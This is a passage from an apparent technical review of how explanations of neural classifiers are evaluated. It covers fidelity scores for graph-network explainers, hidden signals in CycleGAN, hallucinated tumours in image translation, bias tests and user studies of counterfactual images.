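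Wu and colleagues try to fix this by completing each explanation into a realistic graph before running f on it. They argue that the unusual structure of a fragment affects f's output separately from the evidence the fragment contains, so the output alone doesn't measure the effect of the evidence. With s for the explanation and s* for a completed graph, they estimate

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_{s*} P(s* | s) · Σ_{s′} P(y | s*, s′) P(s′)

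Here do(s) means that we set the subgraph to s instead of observing it, and s′ runs over the subgraphs that could have led to s*. In practice, a generator draws a set of completions and the method averages f's outputs for them. In one example, f scored the explanation of a negative film review at only 0.385 for "negative", although the explanation contained "weak" and a link between "n't" and "funny". Averaging over 50 completed graphs gave an estimate of 0.913.

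The generator encodes the graph and gives each possible edge a probability. It learns from a reconstruction loss, a loss that groups graphs of the same class, and a Wasserstein discriminator that compares its output with real graphs. The discriminator pushes the generator to produce realistic graphs, which is useful here because the aim is to give f an input it can classify reliably.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by their average score and compared the result with a reference ranking. For the first two datasets, the reference ranking was based on the share of selected edges that lay in the motif or digit. For Graph-SST2, a set of film-review sentences, it was based on which explanations 70 volunteers chose as best. The table gives the correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

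| Dataset | Explanation alone | Completed graphs |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST graphs | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent explainers. However, the completed graphs are still far from normal inputs for f. On the MNIST graphs, the six explainers' scores range from 10.8% to 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Completing the true motifs in TR3 raises f's mean score from 0.438 to 0.603, which closes less than a third of the gap to whole graphs.

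One reason is that this generator can only add edges between nodes already in the explanation. If the explanation is a nitro group, it can't restore the carbon ring. A generator that could add atoms would have a different problem. In the earlier example of a classifier that relies on chlorine, a realistic completion of the nitro group might often include chlorine, because the two occur together in the data. The nitro group would then appear to explain a prediction that came from the added chlorine.

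### Removing only a few edges

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) avoids a second generator by making smaller changes. Its robust Fidelity-plus removes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ instead of removing them all. Its robust Fidelity-minus keeps the whole explanation, and keeps each other edge with probability α₂. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the original scores, while α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so both scores are zero.

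The robust scores use α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and average over 50 random draws. For a molecule with 30 bonds and a six-bond explanation, the original Fidelity-minus deletes 24 bonds, while the robust version deletes 2.4 on average. In the paper's theoretical model, the chance that f behaves like an ideal classifier is (1/(d + 1))^δ for a graph that is d edges away from a typical one. With δ = 0.1, f would behave like the ideal classifier 72% of the time after 24 deletions and 90% of the time after two. But the signal is weak, because more than half of the draws for robust Fidelity-plus would remove none of the six bonds.

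Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on explanations of known quality. They removed some edges from the planted motif, added unrelated ones, and measured the edit distance from the original. As this distance grows, a good Fidelity-plus score should fall (ideally a correlation of −1) and a good Fidelity-minus score should rise (ideally +1). GCN and GIN are two types of graph network.

| Model and dataset | Fidelity-plus, original | Fidelity-plus, robust | Fidelity-minus, original | Fidelity-minus, robust |
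|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

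The correlation for the original Fidelity-plus has the wrong sign in four of eight cases, including both on Tree-Cycles, a dataset also used to test the adversarial explainers. The correlations for the robust scores are almost perfect in seven cases, which is a large improvement. However, Zheng and colleagues calculate each correlation among explanations with the same share of unrelated edges, then average the results, so the test doesn't show whether the scores penalize explanations that include more of these edges. They use this method because Fidelity ignores the size of an explanation, a limitation they say their scores share.

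Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove that this limitation is serious in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. If a network with one round of message passing classifies the first node in a chain, the class depends only on that node and its neighbour. An explanation containing just the edge between them gets the same Fidelity-plus as one containing the entire chain, because removing either explanation isolates the first node. The robust version has the same problem, because it removes the important edge with the same probability however many irrelevant edges the explanation includes.

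Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. If only one edge matters and the test deletes one at random, it hits that edge half the time in a two-edge explanation but only 5% of the time in a 20-edge one. Azzolin and colleagues tried this on GSAT, a network that selects its own explanation subgraphs. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while robust Fidelity-plus rose slightly, from 18 to 21. ACGAN-GNNExplainer's Fidelity-plus on Mutagenicity also changes little as the explanation grows, from 0.396 with half the edges to 0.387 with 90% of them.

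A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. If any change to a node's surroundings changes the network's output, the only perfectly faithful explanation contains everything that message passing can reach. A useful explanation of such a network has to leave out some edges that have a small effect.

### Planted motifs may not be what f uses

The tests by Wu and Zheng and their colleagues mostly judge a score by how well it agrees with a planted motif or a human judgement, which assumes that the model f relies on the same evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these references might not exactly match the model's decision process.

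A network that distinguishes houses from cycles, for instance, could learn to detect only houses and output "cycle" whenever it doesn't detect one. The planted cycle would still be the expected explanation for half the graphs, even though f doesn't use it. Something similar may have happened in TR3, where Wu and colleagues found that f assigned many different fragments to the cycle class. They attribute this to the off-distribution problem, but it would also happen if "cycle" were f's default output.

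GIN on Tree-Grid may be another case. All the fidelity scores rank the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the expected order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If it doesn't use the planted grid in the expected way, the expected order may be wrong and the scores right. They also find that AUROC agrees perfectly with edit distance, but this doesn't show which ranking is right, because both measures compare an explanation with the same motif without running f.

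Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, provide direct evidence that matching a human reference doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. They trained self-explainable graph networks, a type that includes GSAT, to display explanations very close to the human reference, but the networks also relied on attributes that these explanations left out.

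### Testing the scores on known failures

The same paper uses such deceptive networks to test faithfulness scores. In its simplest dataset, RBGV, a graph's class depends on whether it has more red or blue nodes, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. The highlighted node encodes the answer, like the corner pixels in the earlier example, but does not show how the network counted the colours. They did the same with background pixels in digits, uninformative atoms in molecules and punctuation in film reviews. The resulting networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones, or more accurate.

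The table shows how often these explanations were rejected using each score. The ranges cover three types of network. EST, the paper's own score, tests sufficiency under all the kinds of change that the other sufficiency scores use.

| Score | RBGV | Digits | Molecules | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fidelity-plus | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
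| Robust Fidelity-minus | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Robust Fidelity-plus | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Fidelity-plus accepts at least 95% of the misleading explanations on the molecules, probably because removing the nodes that carry the code changes the network's answer, which makes them look necessary. The robust scores do much better on digits and molecules, but robust Fidelity-minus is worse than the original on RBGV and the reviews. Robust Fidelity-plus can't be calculated on those two datasets because the explanations have no edges to remove. EST does best overall but still misses around half of the cases on RBGV and the reviews.

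These rejection rates don't apply directly to ACGAN-GNNExplainer, because its fixed target model can't learn a code. A useful score must also accept faithful explanations, since a score that rejected every explanation would have a 100% rejection rate. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can get a good Fidelity score even if it has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

### The choice of score and independent tests

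Even without deception, different scores can give different results for the same explanation, as the counting and probability versions of Fidelity do. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses an unfaithfulness score of 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence between f's class probabilities on the whole graph and on the explanation. If f's probability for its predicted class falls from 0.9 on the whole graph to 0.6 on the explanation, this score is 0.20, while Fidelity-minus is 0 in the counting version and 0.3 in the probability version.

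*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such scores down into three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Different choices can reverse the ranking of two explanations. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, argues that no single faithfulness score suits every dataset. For explanations that include node features, it randomises the remaining features and checks whether f's expected score stays nearly the same. For explanations made only of nodes or edges, it uses separate tests of removal and sufficiency.

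None of these evaluations reports a test of GANExplainer, ACGAN-GNNExplainer or GIN-Graph. BAGEL and the paper by Wu and colleagues appeared before all three, and the later work mostly examines artificial explanations or self-explainable networks. Zheng and colleagues list four other evaluation platforms, DIG, GraphFramEx, GraphXAI and GNNX-Bench, which use Fidelity or variants of it. These platforms could compare the two subgraph explainers with other methods under the same conditions, but the off-distribution problem, which Zheng and colleagues say the platforms overlook, would still affect the scores. GIN-Graph would need a different test because it doesn't explain individual graphs, so an evaluator would have no graph from which to remove the explanation.

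## Do generated images tell people the truth about a model?

The visible difference between a face and its counterfactual may not be what changed f's answer, though people who compare the two naturally assume it is. This can happen even when the generator scores well on all its loss terms. The counterfactual can contain signals that networks detect but people can't see, and some of its visible changes may come from the generator's training data and have nothing to do with f.

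### Signals that only a network can read

The cycle loss is supposed to protect the rest of the image, because the networks have to restore the original from the altered version. However, *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that networks can restore details that are invisible in the altered version. CycleGAN was trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps back into photographs. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, but the second network still put the dots back in the right places.

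The map contained the dots as tiny variations in brightness. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, regions that looked empty turned out to be full of detail. To measure how much B depended on this detail, they added random noise z to the map:

V = average of ‖B(A(x) + z) − B(A(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum with noise of only three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect, so most of the information about the photograph was in fine pixel patterns, not in the visible map.

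The networks need a trick like this because many photographs correspond to the same map. A map that shows only streets and buildings can't determine where the trees were. Counterfactuals have the same problem. If a generator turns an X-ray of an enlarged heart into one of a healthy heart, the cycle loss still requires reconstructing the original heart with its exact outline. With ten bins for f's score, the bin number supplies at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about that heart. The more completely the generator removes visible signs of the disease, the more it can reduce the loss by hiding the details elsewhere.

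Hidden signals can also mislead people who look at difference maps, which highlight the pixels that changed. When Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a photograph, the map changed well beyond the tree.

The noise test would work on an explainer too. One would add faint noise to the altered face and use the networks to reconstruct the original. If the old hair colour no longer comes back, although the altered face looks the same as before, the cycle loss was low because of a hidden signal. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses a filter instead of noise. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, and sets the coefficients of the finest patterns to zero. The filtered images look almost the same as the unfiltered ones. The filter also removes some genuine detail, such as small spots inside cell nuclei, so a failed reconstruction is more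 convincing evidence of a hidden signal when the same filter does little damage to real images.

### Changes that only f responds to

The loss term that ties the generator to f can lead to a similar problem. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until B produced an aerial photograph of their choice. The adjusted map looked the same as the original. An explainer's f-term gives the generator much the same task, which is to change an image until a network returns a particular output. B was trained together with A and became easier to manipulate as training went on. Because f is frozen, this can't happen to it, but ordinary classifiers are already vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

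A generator could therefore add a smile that the discriminator classifies as real and a faint pattern that moves f's output to the requested score. The face would look real, but the smile would have no effect on the score.

To check for this, one can divide the difference between the two images into a coarse part, which passes through a filter like the one above, and a fine part, which is the rest. Adding each part separately to the original shows which one f responds to. The hypothetical scores below are for a face that f scores at 0.1 for smiling and a counterfactual that it scores at 0.9.

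| What changed f's answer | f's score with only the coarse change | f's score with only the fine change |
|---|---|---|
| The visible smile | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| A faint pattern | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Both together | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A high score in the last column doesn't always indicate a perturbation, because some diseases change the texture of tissue and a good classifier should respond to those changes. Researchers also need to show people the original with only the fine change added. If people see no difference but f's output changes, the visible counterfactual is misleading.

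The classifier affects how serious these problems are. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the search for a counterfactual has too few constraints and can easily introduce irrelevant changes, particularly when the classifier f is poorly calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 belong to the class.

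### Tumours that come from the training data

A visible change may also reflect the images used to train the generator. Cohen, Luck and Honari demonstrated this with synthetic brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They trained networks to convert one type of MRI scan, Flair, into another, T1, which shows the same brain with different contrast. Half of the Flair scans showed a tumour. For CycleGAN, they varied the share of T1 training scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, then used a separate classifier to look for tumours in the converted test scans.

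The more tumours there were among the T1 scans used to train CycleGAN, the more the classifier detected in the converted scans. When none of the T1 training scans showed tumours, the network removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and when they all showed tumours, it added tumours to healthy patients' scans.

The adversarial loss rewards the generator for adding tumours when they are more common in the target scans than in the source scans, because it trains the generator to match the target distribution. If half of the source scans and 80% of the target scans show tumours, the generator has to add a tumour to at least 30 of every 100 source scans. The cycle loss doesn't prevent this, since the network can hide the information it needs to undo the change in the generated image.

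Cohen and colleagues also tested two methods that learn from matched pairs of scans. One gives the discriminator both the original scan and the converted one. The classifier's diagnoses were more stable with this method, but the tumours still grew larger as their share in the training data increased. The other method has no discriminator and minimises the average difference between pixels. The share of tumours in the training data affected it the least, although it failed on tumours when the training data contained none. The paired methods had some advantage in this comparison, because their source and target scans always had the same share of tumours, whereas CycleGAN's usually did not. The classifier used to count tumours was also only 80% accurate.

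When an explainer sorts real images into bins by f's score, f determines the mix of images in each bin. This is why, in the earlier example, the generator could learn to add signs of age from brains with high scores for Alzheimer's disease. A modified version of the experiment by Cohen and colleagues would expose features that f doesn't require, by keeping f fixed and retraining the generator on a different mix, for example with equally many old and young patients in every bin. If the signs of age disappear and f still gives the requested scores, they weren't necessary for those scores.

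Generators also remove things by accident. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021) applied the progressive method described earlier to a classifier of chest X-rays, and added a loss meant to preserve small objects. For X-rays with a visible pacemaker, a separate detector found the pacemaker in only 52% of the counterfactuals, compared with 40% under the ordinary pixel loss. The detector is about 80% accurate, so it probably missed some pacemakers that were still there. In further experiments, pacemakers had little influence on the classifier, but someone who saw the pacemaker vanish as the diagnosis changed could easily have concluded that the classifier relied on it.

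### A smile classifier with a planted bias

Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals a fault by training a classifier with a known fault. In their 2019 paper, Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men, and another on photographs with no link between smiling and gender. They generated counterfactual images for both and ran a gender classifier on the results.

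| Smile classifier | Requested answer | Faces whose gender changed | Generated faces classified as male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 12% | 52% |
| Biased | Not smiling | 35% | 18% |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 7% | 48% |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 8% | 47% |

The figures for the unbiased classifier show how often gender appears to change without any planted bias, either because the generator alters it by accident or because the gender classifier makes mistakes. The planted bias raises that rate by 27 percentage points when the generator removes a smile, but by only 5 when it adds one.

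The results for the unbiased classifier suggest that about 48% of the original faces were male. If so, the explanations for the biased classifier turned roughly two-thirds of the men into women when removing a smile, but only about 15% of the women into men when adding one. The training photographs may explain this difference. If the people who weren't smiling included both men and women, a female face was conclusive evidence of "not smiling", but a male face was only weak evidence of "smiling". A classifier that learned this would respond more strongly to a change from male to female than to the reverse, and explanations that showed this difference would be accurate.

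However, the experiment doesn't establish that the changes in gender come from the classifier. The paper doesn't specify which photographs trained each generator, and it cites Cohen and colleagues for the point that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias. If the generator for the biased classifier learned from the biased photographs, it might have associated smiles with men regardless of f. Training generators for both classifiers on the same balanced photographs would separate the two effects.

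It is also unclear how often the explanations should have changed the person's gender. The biased classifier could have relied mainly on gender or mainly on the mouth, and the paper doesn't report figures that would help settle this, such as how often the classifier recognised that a woman was smiling. Without them, 12% and 35% show that the explanations differ between the two classifiers, but not whether they represent the bias correctly.

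### Did people notice the bias?

Singla and colleagues then showed these explanations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw how a face changed and chose between "smile" and "smile and gender". There were 200 faces for each classifier, and a majority of eight votes decided the answer for each face.

The paper reports 93.75% accuracy for "bias detection", but it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers because smiling was the class being explained. The majority of workers chose "smile" for 100% of the faces from the unbiased classifier and 87.5% of those from the biased one, which averages to 93.75%. The accuracy would therefore have been higher if nobody had noticed the bias. Workers noticed a change in gender in only 12.5% of the biased cases (25 of 200 faces). If "smile and gender" were the correct answer for the biased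 classifier, the overall accuracy would be 56%, compared with 50% for always answering "smile".

"Smile" was often an accurate description of what the workers saw, because most of the explanations didn't change gender, according to the gender classifier. Singla and colleagues say that 12.5% is close to the gender classifier's own rate. That is true for added smiles (12%) but not for removed ones (35%).

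The result also looks better if we judge the classifiers instead of the individual faces. The majority noticed a gender change in 25 faces for the biased classifier and none for the unbiased one, which is very unlikely to be chance. An auditor who looked at all 200 explanations might well have become suspicious. But the workers had an advantage over a real auditor because the question suggested gender. The paper also points out that the bias is easier to see next to the unbiased classifier's explanations, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

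### Heart size in X-rays

Singla and colleagues used medical knowledge to check the explanations for X-rays. The heart in the image should grow when the generator raises f's score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They compared heart sizes in four groups: real X-rays that f scored below 0.1, real X-rays that f scored above 0.9, and the counterfactuals generated from each.

The hearts changed as expected. In paired tests, which compare each X-ray with its own counterfactual, the difference was statistically significant in both directions (p well below 0.001).

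Singla and colleagues then test whether the generated hearts are as large as real ones with the same diagnosis. The p-value is above 0.01 for healthy X-rays and below 0.01 for abnormal ones. They conclude that they can't confidently reject the hypothesis that real and generated hearts have the same average size. This is wrong for the abnormal X-rays, because a p-value below 0.01 is evidence at the 1% level that the generated enlarged hearts differ in average size from real ones. The healthy result is inconclusive, because "above 0.01" could mean 0.02 or 0.9, and even a high p-value doesn't prove that two averages are equal.

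The 2021 paper repeats the paired test with the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Doctors usually regard a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of cardiomegaly. The ratio again rose and fell with the diagnosis (p < 0.0001), and the researchers conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant information.

If the generator enlarges the heart to raise the classifier f's score for cardiomegaly, that doesn't show that f relies on heart size. The discriminator learns from real X-rays that f scores highly, and most of these show large hearts because f is reasonably accurate. The generator would therefore tend to enlarge the heart even if f recognised the disease from something else that occurs with it. Widening only the heart in a real X-ray and checking whether f's score rises would be more informative.

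### Five user studies

Other studies measure whether generated images help people. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactual X-rays on people without medical training. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* and *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) report a study with radiologists. The images in that study came from an autoencoder, not an adversarial generator, but the question of whether they help people applies to both.

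| Study | Participants | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining in Style* | Number not given in the main text | Match animations that change the same attribute | Attributes chosen by how much they differ between classes | 92–98% correct, against 65–91% |
| Singla and colleagues, faces | Online workers, eight votes per question | Say who looks younger or smiles more; name the attribute that changes | – | 78–84% correct; 77% correct |
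| Singla and colleagues, X-rays | 12 radiology residents | Rate their understanding of f's decision from 1 to 5 | No explanation, heatmap, CycleGAN | 3.72, against 3.14, 3.31 and 3.24 |
| Mertes and colleagues | 118 people, nearly all without healthcare experience | Predict f's answer with the explanation in view | Two kinds of heatmap | Significantly better |
| *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* | Two radiologists | Rate their confidence that f is right from 1 to 5 | Heatmaps | 0.15 points more confidence when f was right |

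These tasks measure different abilities. A person may recognise what changes in a picture but be unable to predict f's answer, and may predict most of f's answers without discovering that f relies on the wrong thing.

### Recognising the change

*Explaining in Style*, the paper on StylEx, tests whether people can recognize the attributes StylEx finds. Participants saw animations of an attribute changing, such as pupils growing larger, and had to pick another animation that changed the same attribute. A second group described single attributes in one to four words. For the attribute with the largest effect on perceived age, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of StylEx's attributes, all the descriptions had at least one word in common, compared with fewer than half of the attributes from the comparison method.

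In the leaf results, participants recognised attributes about equally well regardless of how often those attributes changed f's answer, so recognition isn't evidence of faithfulness. Participants matched 92% of StylEx's attributes correctly and 91% of the comparison method's. But in the automatic test described earlier, StylEx's attributes changed f's answer for 91% of the leaves, and the comparison method's did so for only 15%.

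The workers in the 2019 study by Singla and colleagues also did well when the changes were large. They identified the younger of two versions of a face in 94% of cases when the versions came from opposite ends of f's scale, and in 73% when the difference could be smaller. When choosing which of four attributes was changing, they were right 99% of the time for smiles but only 50% of the time for fringes, which the generator changed more subtly.

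### Rating one's own understanding

In the 2021 study, 12 radiology residents each looked at six X-rays. For each X-ray, they made their own diagnosis and saw f's. They then rated how well they understood f's decision, first without an explanation and then with a heatmap, a CycleGAN animation and the researchers' own counterfactual animation, shown in random order.

The counterfactuals had the highest average rating, but the only significant difference was between them and no explanation (p = 0.018). They weren't significantly better than the heatmap or CycleGAN. The test treats the 288 ratings as independent, although each resident gave 24 of them, so the p-value is unreliable.

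The residents chose the counterfactual as the most helpful explanation in 57% of cases. The paper's results table gives 0.24, but this is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic fits 57% much better.

The residents' comments raise doubts about what the ratings measure. Even without an explanation, 23 responses attributed a good understanding of f's decision to its being correct, or to the assumption that f reasoned as a radiologist would. One resident assumed that f compared the width of the heart with that of the chest. Someone who assumes this will feel they understand f whether or not f measures the heart. An animation of a growing heart would strengthen the belief, even if the growth came from the training data.

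Realism didn't make the explanations more informative either. The residents rated CycleGAN's images higher than the counterfactuals for visual quality (4.55 against 4.24) and for looking like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). But CycleGAN, whose loss doesn't include f, changed f's diagnosis of cardiomegaly in only 43% of cases, compared with 91% for the counterfactuals. Some of its images were virtually identical to the original, so they looked realistic but were useless as explanations.

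### Predicting the model's answer

Mertes and colleagues gave their participants a more objective task. Their classifier, f, detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 91.7% accuracy. To explain it, they added a term to CycleGAN's loss that penalizes generated images f doesn't assign to the opposite class. With this penalty, f assigned 95% of the generated images to the opposite class, up from 38%.

Each participant saw only one type of explanation. For each of 12 X-rays, they gave their own diagnosis and then predicted f's, using a slider that faded from the original into the counterfactual or a heatmap. After each prediction, they saw f's actual diagnosis. The classifier was wrong about six of the X-rays, so a participant who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed that f was also correct would have predicted its diagnosis correctly only half the time. This was a useful precaution because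 a pilot study had shown that people often project their own reasoning onto the classifier.

The counterfactual reveals f's prediction, because the system uses that prediction to set which way the X-ray changes. If moving the slider clears the lungs, f must have predicted "pneumonia", and if it makes them cloudier, f must have predicted "healthy". A participant who noticed this could work out almost every prediction without knowing anything about how f works. The heatmaps showed which areas f's prediction was based on but provided no such clue. The participants with counterfactuals did significantly better, but this may be due more to the clue than to a better understanding of f.

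In a stronger test, people would study some explanations and then predict f's answers for new X-rays without seeing explanations for them. The test should also include a group that sees only real X-rays with f's answers, which are much easier to produce than explanations. None of the five studies includes such a group.

Mertes and colleagues also report that counterfactuals increased trust and satisfaction, and they treat the increased trust as a success. But the classifier was wrong about half of the X-rays in the study, and participants saw its answers without being told whether they were right. An explanation that helped participants notice the classifier's mistakes should probably have made them trust it less.

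### Finding mistakes

In the Latent Shift study, two radiologists judged whether f's positive predictions were correct. They assessed 240 predictions, half of them false, once with heatmaps and once with an animated counterfactual. An ideal explanation would raise their confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the false ones. The counterfactual raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points (p = 0.01), a small effect next to the standard deviation of 0.95. Confidence in false predictions also rose slightly. The counterfactuals may therefore have made the radiologists a little better at distinguishing correct predictions from false ones, but did not make them more suspicious of the false ones.

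The same study found that the regions its explanations highlighted overlapped little with the regions experts had marked as diseased. It still concludes, based on the radiologists' assessments, that the classifiers generally use the right features. The radiologists could judge whether a change made medical sense, but they couldn't see whether f depended on it. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted StylEx to chest X-rays and likewise asked radiologists to rate how clinically relevant the explanations were. A high rating in such a study is evidence that the explanations are plausible. If f had a fault, a high rating could even be a bad sign, as in the earlier chlorine example.

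The residents in the 2021 study may have seen such a fault. In 17 responses, they mentioned changes in brightness, density or other properties that have nothing to do with cardiomegaly. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to use these properties as a shortcut, and say that this needs more analysis. However, the residents made the same kind of comment equally often about CycleGAN, which was trained without f. The changes may therefore come from the training images, since X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts may tend to differ in brightness. The classifier could still have learned the same pattern from the same kind of data. Running f on real X-rays with only their brightness changed would help settle the question, and wouldn't require a generator.

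## Is the discriminator needed?

A generator can learn to change f's prediction without a discriminator, and there are other ways to make its images realistic. The few experiments that remove the discriminator mostly measure how realistic the images look and how much of the original they preserve, and the results on those measures are mixed.

### Removing the adversarial loss

The most direct test is in an appendix to the 2019 paper by Singla and colleagues. They retrained their explainer for a classifier of young and old faces, each time switching off one part of the loss.

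| Part of the loss removed | FID (lower is better) | Latent closeness | Face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial loss | 67.2 | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| Penalty on the gap between f's score and the requested score | 44.9 | 77.2% | 99.4% |
| Reconstruction and cycle losses | 72.2 | 16.6% | 0.0% |

Without the adversarial loss, the images are less realistic, but the face-recognition network still matches almost all of them to the right person. Removing the reconstruction and cycle losses harms realism slightly more and loses the person's identity completely. On the same task, xGEM, the autoencoder method, has an FID of 117.9. The version without the adversarial loss scores much better, keeping almost four-fifths of the full model's lead over xGEM.

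The experiment may not remove the discriminator entirely. In the printed formulas, the f-term includes the discriminator's score for how well an image fits its bin, and that term stayed on.

The high identity scores may also be less impressive than they look. Removing the adversarial loss raises the FID only from 67.5 to 69.7 among faces that f scores as young, but from 74.4 to 105.7 among those it scores as old. We would expect this pattern if most of the original faces were young and the generator changed f's score with patterns too faint to see. The "old" faces would still look young and be easy to recognise as the same people. The discriminator would then mainly force a visible change, which, as the previous section explained, may not be the change f responds to. A plot of requested against actual scores would help check this, but Singla and colleagues show one only for the effect of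 the f-term.

The results are also erratic, perhaps because each comes from a single training run. Multiplying the weight of the adversarial loss by ten worsened the FID to 63.0. Multiplying it by 100 improved the FID to 44.3, but the face-recognition network then recognised only 18% of the faces.

*Towards Explainable Land Cover Mapping* (2023) reports a larger effect on f's predictions. The full method changed the prediction for only 43.8% of test samples. Removing the generator loss, presumably the adversarial term, raised this to 83.7%, but the counterfactuals were less plausible and the average change to the input was about four times as large. Part of this difference in size may come from samples that the full method barely altered and so failed to explain. Removing the size penalty but keeping the generator loss raised the success rate to 99.6%, with input changes 20 times as large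 as the full method's.

Experiments with agents that play Atari games are harder to interpret. Here a counterfactual is an altered game screen on which the agent would choose a different action. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) found that a version without adversarial training produced screens that were not fully realistic. But that version also lacked an encoder and an autoencoder, so its generator had to redraw the screen from the agent's internal representation, which may omit details that don't affect the agent's choice.

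The follow-up, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), describes ten simplified versions of the method. One keeps the encoder and discriminator but replaces the autoencoder and the search with a manual change to the agent's action probabilities. Its images are as good as the full method's, so the autoencoder apparently isn't what makes them realistic. Because this version keeps both the encoder and the discriminator, the comparison doesn't separate their contributions.

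The papers on the subgraph explainers GANExplainer and ACGAN-GNNExplainer don't include a test of whether the discriminator is needed. The StylEx comparison described earlier also doesn't test this, because it removes f from the generator's training and keeps the discriminator.

### Autoencoders

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and learns to reconstruct the image from it, usually with a loss that compares pixels. Suppose the code doesn't specify which of two neighbouring pixels contains a dark hair, and both are equally likely. If the loss is the squared pixel error, the best reconstruction makes both pixels grey. A discriminator could learn that real photographs don't have such smudges, which is why GANs tend to produce sharper images. GANs also don't need to calculate how probable an image is.

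In *DISSECT*, Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) compared autoencoders with the method of Singla and colleagues on the same datasets and classifiers. One of the autoencoders was CSVAE, which stores class-related features in a separate part of its code. The datasets included 3D Shapes, which contains computer-drawn objects in coloured rooms, and SynthDerm, which contains artificial images of skin lesions. To measure realism, the researchers trained a new classifier to tell real images from generated ones, so the best result for an explainer is 50% classifier accuracy.

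| Dataset and method | Correlation between requested and actual score | Counterfactuals that f puts in the requested class | Accuracy at telling real from generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, CSVAE | 0.3 | 64.6% | 100% |
| 3D Shapes, Singla and colleagues | 0.8 | 98.4% | 50.1% |
| SynthDerm, CSVAE | 0.25 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| SynthDerm, Singla and colleagues | 0.87 | 80.7% | 50.1% |
| CelebA, CSVAE | 0.00 | 50.2% | 100% |
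| CelebA, Singla and colleagues | 0.85 | 99.2% | 49.9% |

CSVAE's 86.7% on SynthDerm is misleading because it comes mostly from requests for benign lesions. When the requested class was melanoma, f classified only 5% of CSVAE's images as melanoma, compared with 87% for the adversarial method.

The adversarial method is clearly better, but the discriminator may not be the reason. CSVAE uses f's predictions as labels, while the adversarial method also uses f's gradient and a penalty for missing the requested score. Ghandeharioun and colleagues added f's gradient to five other autoencoders, which still failed on 3D Shapes. However, the added term only rewarded codes to which f was sensitive, without targeting a particular score. A fairer test would train an autoencoder with the same f-based loss term as the adversarial method.

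### Reusing a generator

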